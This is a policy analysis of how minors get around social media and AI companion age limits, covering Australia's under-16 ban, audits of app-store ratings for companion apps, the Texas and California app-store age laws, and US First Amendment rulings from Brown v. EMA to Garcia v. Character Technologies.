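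About a quarter of the children who had accounts beforehand had none three months later, but most of them still used at least one restricted platform, either without logging in or through someone else's account. Only about 6% of the original account holders had stopped using the platforms altogether. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, similarly found that adherence to the ban fell to about 5% of teenagers.

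### How Australian children kept their accounts

Half of the children who still had an account told eSafety that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Thirty-seven percent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% had gone through an age check that got their age wrong. Fewer had a parent's help (11%), had opened a new account after losing one (9%) or used a VPN (7%). Children could give more than one reason.

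eSafety concluded that the platforms' inaction was the main cause. That seems right, though the two most common answers overlap more than the conclusion suggests. A platform that believes a user is 17 has little reason to ask. Some children who gave a false age to get past the old limit of 13 will already have appeared to be over 16.

Australian parents gave their children much less help than American parents had given with Facebook accounts in 2011. They may agree more with the age limit (about two-thirds supported it), but their children also rarely needed help. If the checks improve, more children may ask for help.

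Some platforms made their age checks easy to get around. eSafety found that some had invited children who had already declared an age under 16 to try an age check anyway, and that some let a child repeat the same check until the result was 16 or over. The regulator also found that parents often had no effective way to report an under-age account.

In March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October the government was planning to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg story. All the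 surveys therefore cover a period before any company had paid a fine for doing too little. American game shops also took several years to enforce their age limit well.

### Under-16s compared with 16-year-olds

eSafety compared the children in its survey only with their own earlier answers. The regulator also questioned about 200 teenagers who were 16 or older by the second survey, but left them out of its analysis. Their answers could have shown whether social media was becoming more or less popular among teenagers in general.

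Barnes and colleagues did use an older group. In a regression discontinuity design, they compared teenagers just under 16 with teenagers just over 16, reasoning that the two groups should be almost identical except for the law. They found no clear difference in daily use, but their sample was far too small to detect one, because only 87 teenagers were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included. The estimate was about 5 percentage points, with an error range from −92 to +83, which covers nearly every possible result. The researchers had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points, and hardly anyone expected the law to have that large an effect in three months.

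In the full age groups, which are larger, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. This gives a difference-in-differences estimate of −18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Half of that gap comes from the rise among the older teenagers, which might be chance. The comparison was also chosen after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test. eSafety found that about three in five 10- to 15-year-olds used social media daily both before and after the law. The law may have reduced daily use somewhat at 14 and 15, but the evidence for this is weak.

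A comparison of 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds would also miss any effect that the two groups share. If a 15-year-old's friends leave Snapchat, it becomes less useful to the 16-year-old in the same class. Bursztyn and colleagues found that such social effects matter a great deal. Teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers had, and they thought those who complied were less popular. Compliance is far below two-thirds, so each teenager has a good reason to stay.

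There are some signs of movement in the other direction. The share of children who told eSafety that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that children without it were missing out. Stronger enforcement could raise compliance enough to make staying off normal, but compliance in the first three months was not close to that level.

### Moves to other apps and to AI companions

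Some of the children's activity seems to have moved to other services. In the eSafety survey, the share of children who used Pinterest rose from 17% to 22%, and the share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 41% to 52%. Daily online gaming rose slightly. Reddit, which is on the restricted list, also gained young users. Without a comparison group, it's hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway.

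A move to AI companions would matter more for chatbot policy, because Australia's social media limit doesn't cover them and a lonely 14-year-old could replace friends on Snapchat with one. The surveys have found no such move so far. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, between 23% and 40% of each age group thought they spent less time with AI companions than before the law, while 8% to 12% thought they spent more. The law probably wasn't the main reason for this reported drop, because the age groups included 16-year-olds, to whom it didn't apply. Few under-16s had yet needed a substitute, since most could still use Snapchat and TikTok.

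## Technical audits of apps and app-store age gates

Australia left each social media platform to work out which of its users were under 16. Several US states are instead trying a system where the app store or operating system establishes a child's age once and passes it to every app. In Texas, a parent must also approve each app after having a chance to see its age rating.

That rating is a poor guide for companion apps. In July 2026, the ad-quality company DeepSee published a study of 4,346 of them, and 60% had ratings that allow minors, according to PPC Land (2026). More than a thousand had Apple's lowest rating, 4+.

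### How an app gets its rating

To get an Apple age rating, a developer fills in a questionnaire about how often the app contains profanity, realistic violence, sexual content and so on. Apple's system turns the answers into a rating, as Apple's *Set an app age rating* explains. Developers can choose a higher rating than the system produces.

In July 2025 Apple announced that it would replace its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and keep 4+ and 9+. It re-rated all existing apps using answers their developers had already given, and required developers to complete a longer questionnaire, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). Apple also told developers to take chatbot features into account, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*.

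Under Apple's current *Age ratings values and definitions*, an app is rated 18+ if it has a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". But none of Apple's categories covers companionship as such. A bot that plays a 9-year-old's best friend, remembers her secrets and asks her to come back tomorrow could get a 4+ rating even if its developer answered Apple's questionnaire honestly, provided it stays away from romance, health advice and the other listed subjects. California's legal definition of a companion chatbot depends on the relationship with the user, which Apple's questionnaire doesn't cover.

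The questions about frequency are also hard to answer for a chatbot. Infrequent sexual content leads to a 13+ rating and frequent sexual content to 18+. A developer can count the sex scenes in a game, but how often a chatbot produces sexual content depends mostly on what users ask for and what the model will generate.

Google Play uses a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), the joint system of the ESRB and its foreign counterparts. The developer fills it in once and receives a rating from each authority, including an ESRB label for the United States. False answers can get an app suspended or removed, according to Google's *How content ratings are assigned*. Google tells users that developers and the IARC are responsible for ratings.

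Three ESRB raters watched footage of a boxed game before agreeing on its label. SuperParent's *Google Play Store Wrestles With Violent, Disturbing Games Rated as Kid-Friendly*, citing Wired, reports that many games on Google Play reach the public without any human review. One game, *Mad Max Zombies*, had its rating corrected only after Wired's journalists sent Google a list of unsuitable games. It came back as *Mad War Zombies* with a European rating of 12.

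Ratings for boxed games also depended on the maker's honesty, but Take-Two lost millions when the ESRB changed the rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The developer of a little-known girlfriend app risks losing only one app-store listing and may be able to submit a similar app under another name.

### The ratings of companion apps

DeepSee's study covered 1,464 listings on Google Play and 2,882 on Apple's store. On Apple's store, 51% of listings were rated 12+ or lower. Subtracting these from the total of similarly rated listings across both stores leaves 1,120 on Google Play rated Teen or lower, or about 77% of its listings. Apps rated 4+ on Apple's store included *AI Boyfriend Chat - Husby* and *ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend*. On Google Play, *Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI* was rated Everyone and had a reported one million downloads.

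These are shares of listings, and most listings have few users. On Apple's store, apps rated 17+, including the best-known companions, made up 49% of the sample but had received 81% of user reviews. Google Play did worse with the most popular apps. Character.AI, with 50 million downloads, and Replika were both rated Teen there. Lovey Dovey, a romantic companion that Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) calls the most lucrative such product of 2025, also had a teen rating.

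DeepSee relied on the stores' listings and didn't test what most of the apps would say, so a low rating in its data isn't always wrong. Some companions may be harmless enough for a 13-year-old. The study also used Apple's older scale, which phones with older software still show, so a girlfriend app rated 4+ in the data might show 18+ on a newer phone. DeepSee sells tools for screening advertising space, so it has some interest in finding that ratings are unreliable.

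The comparison between stores avoids some of these problems because it involves the same products. Of 306 apps available on both, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple. Only four had the opposite combination. PPC Land concludes that the developers gave the two stores different answers. Some may have, but identical answers can also produce different ratings. Apple's old scale, for example, gave 17+ to any app with unrestricted web access. Either way, a parental limit of Teen on an Android phone would allow Character.AI, while a similar limit on an iPhone would block it.

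Ratings also change over time. DeepSee found 252 apps whose Apple rating had changed, 132 downward and 120 upward. Fifty-seven had gone from 17+ to 4+. On Google Play most changes were upward, but Replika went from Mature 17+ to Teen. The developers may have removed adult content in some cases, but DeepSee's data can't show whether they did.

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) got different results in a smaller academic audit, *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. They searched both stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" and identified 489 apps. In December 2025 they tried out 30: the ten with the most reviews, ten from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from below it. Twenty-four of the 30 had an adult rating in at least one store.

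That is 80%, compared with about 40% in DeepSee's study. The search terms probably matter more than popularity, since two of the three would mostly find romantic apps. Popularity can't be the main reason for the gap, because eight of the ten least-reviewed apps also had an adult rating. With only ten apps in each group, chance could also account for part of it.

Adult-rated apps often did little to check age. Five of the 24 never asked users to confirm their age. Most of the others accepted a statement or a date of birth, and the two that offered a check by an outside company made it optional. Only four of the 30 apps had parental controls, and all four were in the top ten. Brigham and colleagues always entered a birth date of 1 January 2000, so they saw what the apps asked an adult but did not test whether the apps would refuse a child.

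Campaign groups have reported similar problems. According to Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent*, a researcher for Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action reviewed as many Apple apps as possible in 24 hours and found over 200 with worrying content that were rated 4+, 9+ or 12+, including some AI girlfriend apps. The researcher deliberately looked in risky categories, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such apps are across the whole store. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect* names two companion apps rated 4+, AI Friend and Chatti.

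Some apps have store ratings below the developer's own minimum age. Wysa, a mental health chatbot, requires users to be 13, but Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* found that it was rated 9+ by Apple and E (Everyone) on Google Play. The 9+ rating may be correct under Apple's scale, which gives 9+ to apps that cover health and wellness topics. Store ratings describe content, whereas developers usually set a minimum age of 13 because of COPPA. A parent who looks only at the rating would not know that Wysa bans 10-year-olds.

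### Apps for children and accounts that belong to them

The best-known technical audit of children's apps, *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes, Wijesekera et al., 2018), tested data collection in 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps for Android. An automated system ran each app and recorded what data it sent and to whom. Most of the apps potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of code from advertising and analytics companies that developers had built into them. Much of that code had a setting for children's apps, but most developers apparently had not used it or had used it incorrectly. About 19% of the apps collected identifiers or other personal data through code whose terms prohibited its use in children's apps.

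These violations are only potential, because software can observe that an app sent an identifier, but a court would have to decide whether that broke the law. The audit measured privacy rather than access, but it is relevant to age ratings because Google had asked these developers to confirm that their apps complied with COPPA, and their confirmations turned out to be weak evidence of what the apps did.

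App stores have not always used the ages they already had on file. For *Apple's App Store Loopholes Put Children at Risk*, the Tech Transparency Project (2021) registered an Apple account to an imaginary 14-year-old and used it to test 75 apps rated 17+. The store asked the user to confirm they were 17 or over and accepted a tap as confirmation, even though the account's date of birth showed the user was 14. Apple has since changed its account settings, so this result may be out of date.

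DeepSee ran a similar test on Character.AI's own age check, using a new Android device. An account that declared an age under 18 could browse public chats and create characters but couldn't hold an open-ended conversation. Within minutes, a second account on the same device had full access after declaring an adult's date of birth, and the app asked for no proof. This was one test of one app on one day. An age signal from the app store might help close this gap, because both accounts would then have had the same age.

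### Texas: a parent's consent for each app

Texas was due to start enforcing its law on 1 January 2026. A federal judge blocked it shortly before, but an appeals court has let the state enforce it since late May while the case continues, according to Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*. The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) works in this order:

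1. When someone in Texas creates an app-store account, the store must verify their age category by a "commercially reasonable method". The categories are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult.
2. If the person is a minor, the store must link the account to a parent's account. It must also check that the parent is an adult with legal authority over the child.
3. The store must get the parent's consent each time the child wants to download an app, buy one or buy something inside one. Consent in bulk isn't allowed.
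4. The store makes the child's age category, and whether the parent agreed, available to the developer. The developer must use this information to verify the user's age category and then delete it.
5. If the developer makes a significant change to the app, the store has to ask the parent again.

An app's rating doesn't block anything in this system. The developer assigns one of four age categories, and the store can show the parent the rating and the reasons for it. A parent may approve an adult companion app for an 8-year-old. The store must ask for parental consent for a calculator just as it does for a companion app, with exceptions only for certain emergency-service apps and nonprofit admissions tests. A parent who gets thirty requests a year, nearly all for harmless apps, could easily start approving them without looking. If she does look, a low age rating may wrongly reassure her.

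A developer who knowingly misrepresents a rating breaks the law, but a developer is not liable for a wrong rating if they followed "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. Both big app stores already use questionnaires that developers answer themselves, so this defense could shield developers from liability for much of the misrating that DeepSee found.

The duty to ask parents again after a significant change might suit chatbots well. The law counts anything that "materially changes the functionality or user experience", and replacing the model behind a companion may do that. ESRB labels had no equivalent because boxed games changed little after release. But it isn't settled whether a new model counts, and companies have a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't, since they would otherwise have to contact every minor's parent.

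A Texas parent can approve an app openly, without helping the child lie as some parents did with Facebook, and the developer still learns that the user is under 13.

The age check happens when someone creates an account, and PPC Land reports that Apple switched on its Texas system on 4 June 2026 for new accounts only. A 14-year-old who opened her Apple account at 10 could therefore turn 18 before the check applies to her.

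Utah passed its law before Texas did, and the two laws have the same age categories and similar parental consent requirements, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas Is Second State After Utah to Enact App Store Accountability Act*. Louisiana has a similar law. Apple planned to start sharing the ages of new account holders with apps on 6 May 2026 in Utah and 1 July in Louisiana, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. But on 6 July Cobler and Nguyen wrote that neither state's law had gone into effect. It's unclear whether the dates had been postponed or Apple had gone ahead without waiting for enforcement.

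### California: an age from the operating system

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires less of parents and stores. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), the operating system must ask for a child's age or date of birth when a parent sets up the child's phone or computer. Each app must then request an age signal when the user downloads and opens it, and the system returns one of four age brackets, which are the same as those in Texas.

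An app that receives the signal has actual knowledge of the user's age range, so it cannot claim ignorance the way general services could under COPPA. The app must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the signal is wrong. The state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

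Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that no one has to check the age a parent enters. A 14-year-old who sets up her own laptop can claim to be 30, and every app will receive that age. An honest entry by a parent also reaches every app, and it replaces dozens of sign-up forms on which the child could have lied. Whether apps receive the right age therefore depends mostly on who sets up the device. For devices that families already own, the operating system only has to offer a way to add the age, so many parents will probably never add it.

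Shared devices are another weak point. The signal describes the device's main user, so a child who borrows her father's tablet looks like an adult. Under California's *AB 1043*, companies are not liable when someone other than the registered user is on the device.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the law. It argues that the fines will push companies to demand identity documents or face scans even though the law doesn't require them (EFF, 2026). That is plausible, although operating system providers and app stores that make a good-faith effort are not liable for wrong age signals. The group also says the law blocks young people from lawful speech. The provisions in the committee's analysis don't do that directly, because they pass on an age and leave the app or another law to decide what follows.

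The Motion Picture Association, which represents film companies, proposed a more direct way to keep children out. Developers would be able to tell the app store to refuse minors, and would then have no further duties under the Act. The committee objected that any developer who wanted to avoid the cost of compliance would ban minors. Facebook and many other services had done this in response to COPPA.

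### A 14-year-old, an app and a browser

Suppose a 14-year-old wants to use Character.AI, which has both an app and a website. The table shows what she would encounter on each, using a new phone and a new account.

| Stage | Texas, by app | California, by app (from 2027) | Either state, by browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The store verifies that she is 13 to 15 and links her account to a parent's | The operating system asks a parent for her age and accepts the answer | The same setup, but websites don't receive the result |
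| Getting the chatbot | Her parent must approve the download | The Act requires no approval | She types the address |
| Opening it | The app can get her age category and her parent's decision | The app gets her age bracket | The site has only the age she gives, if it asks |
| Easiest way round | An older account or an adult's phone | An adult's age at setup | An earlier year of birth |

For people using the app, both systems would probably improve on what DeepSee found. If a girl opened a second Character.AI account with an adult's date of birth, the app would still receive her age from her phone and should give her the restricted version. In Texas, her mother could also refuse the download.

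A minor can avoid the app-store checks by using a companion product in a browser. The Texas law defines an app store as a service that distributes software applications to users of mobile devices, and its duties for developers apply only to apps available through such a store. Opening a website isn't a download, so the store doesn't have to get a parent's consent. The law probably wouldn't apply even to apps on a laptop, because its definition of a mobile device describes phones and tablets. California's law does cover computers, but its age signal goes to apps and not to websites.

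A company could partly close the gap itself. If the girl logs in to the website with the account she already used in the app, the company may already know that she is a minor. She can avoid that by opening a new account on the website or by using a service that doesn't require one. If her parents use a web filter, it could still block the address.

An early version of California's 2025 bill covered websites, but its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, narrowed it to apps because of technical and policy complications. Her follow-up bill, AB 1856, would have added websites back. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in April 2026, browsers would have passed the age signal to sites that another law already required to verify ages. TechNet, an industry group, objected that websites, unlike apps, don't go through a store and have no common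 system for meeting such a duty. The legislature later dropped the browser and website provisions, and EFF withdrew its opposition to the bill.

Even the April version would have missed any companion site with no legal duty to verify ages. Many of the least careful services may be on the web. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes small companion sites, many built by a single developer, that have weak age checks and attract users banned from stricter platforms. This resembles the move from Pornhub to XVideos after states began to require age checks, though the Bureau's reporting doesn't show how many of these users are minors. Neither DeepSee nor Brigham and colleagues audited companion websites, so there are no comparable figures for the web route that the new laws leave open.

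### Texas since June 2026

No one appears to have published data on whether the Texas law has changed what children can access. Apple and Google have not reported how many accounts they have identified as belonging to minors, how many requests parents have received or how many of those requests parents have refused. No survey has compared Texas teenagers before and after the law took effect.

The little evidence available concerns the software. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* (2025) describes Apple's and Google's systems for passing a user's age category to apps. Apple's doesn't work on iPhones with software older than iOS 26, according to *Declared Age Range*, a discussion on its developer forum. In July 2026 some developers complained that Apple's system reported that no age duties applied, even for a person in Texas with a Texas account. They may have tested with accounts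 that predated the law, or the system may have been malfunctioning. Either way, those apps would not have received a 14-year-old user's age category.

The age check and consent requirement apply only to new accounts. Texas teenagers who opened an account just before 4 June should otherwise be similar to those who opened one just after, so comparing how many in each group installed a companion app would give a good estimate of the law's effect on downloads. Only Apple has the records needed for this comparison. Researchers would have to survey teenagers to find out whether those who didn't install an app used a companion website instead.

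## Court rulings on age limits, from Brown v. EMA to the Texas app-store law

Texas can enforce its app-store law today only because an appeals court has allowed it to while a constitutional challenge continues. Game shops could stop selling M-rated games to under-17s without facing such a challenge, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not shops. When a state requires the same refusal by law, the affected companies can ask a judge to block the law before it takes effect.

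The judge's answer depends heavily on which of three tests applies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) distinguishes them as follows:

- Strict scrutiny applies to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. The state must have a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Almost every law fails.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. The state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
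- Rational-basis review applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity. Any reasonable ground for the law is enough.

### California's ban on selling violent games to minors

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a California law that set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent game to anyone under 18. The law covered games in which the player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. It applied only if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards of what suits them, and lacked serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. Parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could still supply such a game. The games industry sued before California could enforce the law, and the lower courts blocked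 it.

Seven of the nine justices agreed that the law was invalid, but only five joined the main opinion, by Justice Antonin Scalia. California had conceded that games are speech. Scalia wrote that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. California argued that this interaction made games more dangerous. Scalia replied that children had been choosing how stories end since at least 1969, when the first choose-your-own-adventure book appeared, and quoted another judge's view that all literature is interactive. A state that wants to treat chatbots differently from books because chatbots respond to users will have to answer this reasoning.

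California had copied much of its law's wording from a New York law that the Court upheld in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). The New York law banned selling minors sexual magazines that adults could legally buy. Obscenity has no constitutional protection, and the Court let New York define it more broadly for children than for adults. New York therefore needed only a rational basis for believing that the magazines were harmful.

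California tried to do the same for violence. But the legal category of obscenity covers only sexual material, and Scalia wrote that a legislature can't create a new category of unprotected speech because it thinks the speech's harm outweighs its value. He pointed out that Hansel and Gretel kill their captor by baking her in an oven, and he found no long American tradition of keeping violent stories from children, which might have helped California's case.

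A footnote in Justice Scalia's opinion in Brown is important for app stores and chatbots because it addresses parental consent. Scalia accepted that a state could perhaps enforce a parent's own prohibition, for example by making a concert promoter turn away children whose parents have told the promoter they may not attend. But he argued that a state can't make every minor get permission first, because it could then make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally without a parent's written consent. Such a law would impose the government's authority, "subject only to a parental veto". The California law in Brown didn't require parental consent, so lower courts may feel less bound by the footnote than by the rest of the opinion.

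### The research on violent games and the FTC's surveys

Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to satisfy strict scrutiny. The state admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction, based on competing studies, that one existed. Scalia answered that courts defer to such predictions under intermediate scrutiny, but that under strict scrutiny "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

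Most of California's studies reported correlations, and the effects were small. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Craig Anderson, the psychologist whose work California mainly relied on, had testified in a similar case that the effects were about as large as those of television violence. Anderson had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even from a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, which made the Court suspect that it was singling out games. California also claimed that the games were dangerous, but it let any aunt or uncle approve a purchase without proving the relationship.

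California's other justification was that the law helped parents. The FTC had reported in 2009 that the games industry did better than the film and music industries at restricting children's access in shops. Relying on this report, Scalia concluded that the ESRB's voluntary system already did much of what California wanted, and that filling the "remaining modest gap" could not be a compelling interest. Undercover shoppers could still buy M-rated games 20% of the time, but Scalia cited a 2005 study suggesting that about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to under-age customers, so the voluntary limit on games appeared to work about as well as the legal limit on alcohol.

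The Court probably understated the gap, since the 20% seems to leave out local shops, which had been much less strict. However, surveys showing that many 13-year-olds played M-rated games weaken Scalia's argument less than one might expect, because parents took part in most purchases of children's games and could refuse without the state's help.

### Alito, Thomas and Breyer

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have struck down the law only because it was too vague. People disagree about which violence excites a "morbid" interest, so a shop couldn't know which games the law covered. The same objection could apply to a chatbot law with a loose definition. California's current test is whether a system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and a company might reasonably say it can't tell whether its product qualifies.

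Alito also thought the majority was too sure that games were just another medium. He compared reading about Raskolnikov's ax murder of a pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment* with playing a game in which the player sees the victim in three dimensions, swings the ax himself and hears it land. Alito wrote that most people would not experience these the same way. He wanted courts to proceed cautiously with new technology and to accept that legislators may be better placed to assess it.

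Alito's argument is easier to make about companion chatbots than about games. A companion can use a child's name, remember last week's quarrel and reply to whatever the child confides, which a character in a novel cannot do. But only two justices signed his opinion, and it left open whether a clearer law would survive.

Alito also warned that enforcement of the ratings might weaken, since he believed the industry had adopted them for fear of federal regulation and the ruling removed that threat. The FTC's last survey, about a year after the ruling, found no increase in sales to teenagers, so national chains evidently didn't relax enforcement right away.

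In a dissent that no other justice joined, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the founding generation gave parents nearly complete authority over their children, and so would not have understood freedom of speech to include a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. On this view, a state could require a parent's consent for almost any app or chatbot.

Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, accepted that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law met it, because adults could still buy any game and children could still play one with a parent's help. He admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right, but he listed dozens of studies and the warnings of medical associations, and would have deferred to the legislature. He didn't think parental controls were an adequate substitute, since a video explaining how to bypass them on the Xbox 360 had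 more than 47,000 views. He also objected that, under *Ginsberg* and *Brown* together, a state could stop a 13-year-old boy from buying a picture of a nude woman but not a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman, unless she is topless.

*Brown* kept California's ban on selling violent games to minors from taking effect, and the ESRB's ratings stayed voluntary.

### Age checks for pornography

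Fourteen years later Thomas wrote the majority opinion in a case about a 2023 Texas law. The law requires a commercial website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites can check government ID or transaction records. A site that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors access the material.

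The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filters instead. The appeals court went to the other extreme and asked only whether the law was rational. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in these steps:

1. Under *Ginsberg*, a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it.
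2. A power to enforce an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for identification. Shops already do this for alcohol and for sexual magazines.
3. Adults therefore have a right to see the material but no right to see it without proving their age.
4. The burden on adults is only a side effect of a rule about unprotected access by children, so strict scrutiny doesn't apply.

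Thomas compared the law to a ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court upheld in 1968. The ban stopped people from burning their cards in protest, but its purpose was to protect a government document.

The choice of test also changed how much parental controls matter. In 2004 the Court had left a federal internet pornography law blocked because the government hadn't shown that filters would work less well than the law. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas didn't have to choose the least restrictive method, so it could win even if filters were a good alternative. Where strict scrutiny still applies, companies have a strong reason to offer parental controls and to argue that they work. Evidence that filters work poorly, such as Przybylski and Nash's finding on British filters, could help a state defend its law in those cases.

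*Paxton* didn't overrule *Brown*. It concerned material that already had no protection when shown to minors, whereas violent games are protected speech even for children. Thomas cited *Brown* twice without criticism, once for the principle that free speech protections don't change with the medium and once as an example of strict scrutiny applied to a law about minors. The EFF, which opposed the decision, agrees that the ruling's reasoning covers only certain sexual material and not age limits in general.

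The America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group, reads the decision more broadly, arguing that if a government may restrict a product or service in the physical world, it may also restrict the digital counterpart, and that this covers much more than obscenity. That may be right, but only where the state already has the power offline. Under *Brown*, a state can't stop a shop from selling a violent game to a 15-year-old, so the state gains no new power when the game is sold online. It's also hard to name the offline counterpart of a companion chatbot. States can license therapists and restrict escort services, but they generally can't forbid a 15-year-old to have a pen friend.

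*Paxton* supports age checks for chatbots that produce sexual material obscene for minors, but Texas's one-third threshold doesn't suit them. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) explains that a pornography site has a measurable library, while a chatbot has no content until a user asks for it. A legislature could instead require age checks for any service that permits sexual role-play. That would be a new kind of rule, and a court would have to decide whether it covered too much speech that is merely romantic or educational.

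### The Texas app-store case

Texas's app-store law goes much further than its pornography law because it requires a parent's consent for every app. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a youth organization, challenged it separately. On 23 December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law, comparing it to making every bookshop check ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a minor could enter or buy a book.

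The plaintiffs' argument against the Texas law closely follows Scalia's footnote in Brown. Under the law, a 16-year-old needs a parent's approval to download a newspaper's app, even if the parent doesn't object to newspapers. The plaintiffs argued that the law restricts access to protected material, including news and educational content, and overrides parents who would rather supervise their children in their own way.

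Texas replied that the law protects children from "dangerous modern products". According to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law for app downloads* (2026), the state's lawyers pointed out that a child who downloads an app may be agreeing to invasions of privacy and the sale of personal data. This is a better argument than one based on the apps' content, because states have long limited minors' ability to make binding contracts, and those limits don't depend on an app's content. But the law also requires consent for apps that collect no personal data, which suggests that it covers more than this argument can justify.

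In late May 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit lifted the block on the Texas app-store law, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Allows Texas To Enforce Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026) reported. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to restore the block. On 6 July Justice Alito, who handles emergency requests from that circuit, refused in two one-sentence orders.

Those orders didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. Alito gave no reasons, and the full Court issued no opinion. A justice can refuse such a request because the law seems valid, because waiting will do little harm, or because the appeals court should finish its work first. We can infer a little more from the Fifth Circuit's decision, since courts normally consider who is likely to win before they lift a block, but it too was only temporary. The challengers could still win, though by then Apple and Google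 would have spent months checking ages.

Courts elsewhere have reached different results on social media laws:

- In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on minors' use of social media, according to Bissell, in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*.
- In June the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio, whose law requires a parent's consent before under-16s can open accounts. A critical article in Techdirt treated the decision as a sign that courts were extending *Paxton* beyond pornography.
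- Later that month Judge John Gerrard blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rule but left in place a dashboard through which parents can monitor a minor's posts and messages. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reported that Gerrard thought the blocked provisions would probably violate the rights of users and companies.

For now, courts may let a parental consent rule stand in Ohio and block the same rule in Nebraska. This disagreement makes the Supreme Court more likely to take a case eventually.

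### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

These precedents protect companion chatbots only if their output counts as speech, or if users have a right to receive it. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece about a federal proposal on AI accuracy, argues that the output is speech. *Brown* protects video games, which are interactive software sold for profit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as a form of editing. On this argument, a developer who trains a model to be cheerful, religious or skeptical makes similar choices, even without writing each reply.

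Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted part of this reasoning in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a large language model. A novelist chooses each sentence and a game studio at least writes the script, but nobody at Character.AI decides what a character will tell a particular child.

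The leading early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, mostly refused Character.AI's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She also let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app's design, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations.

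Conway left open whether chatbots have free speech protection, though some accounts say she ruled that they don't. She allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech. The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Other judges can consider it but don't have to follow it.

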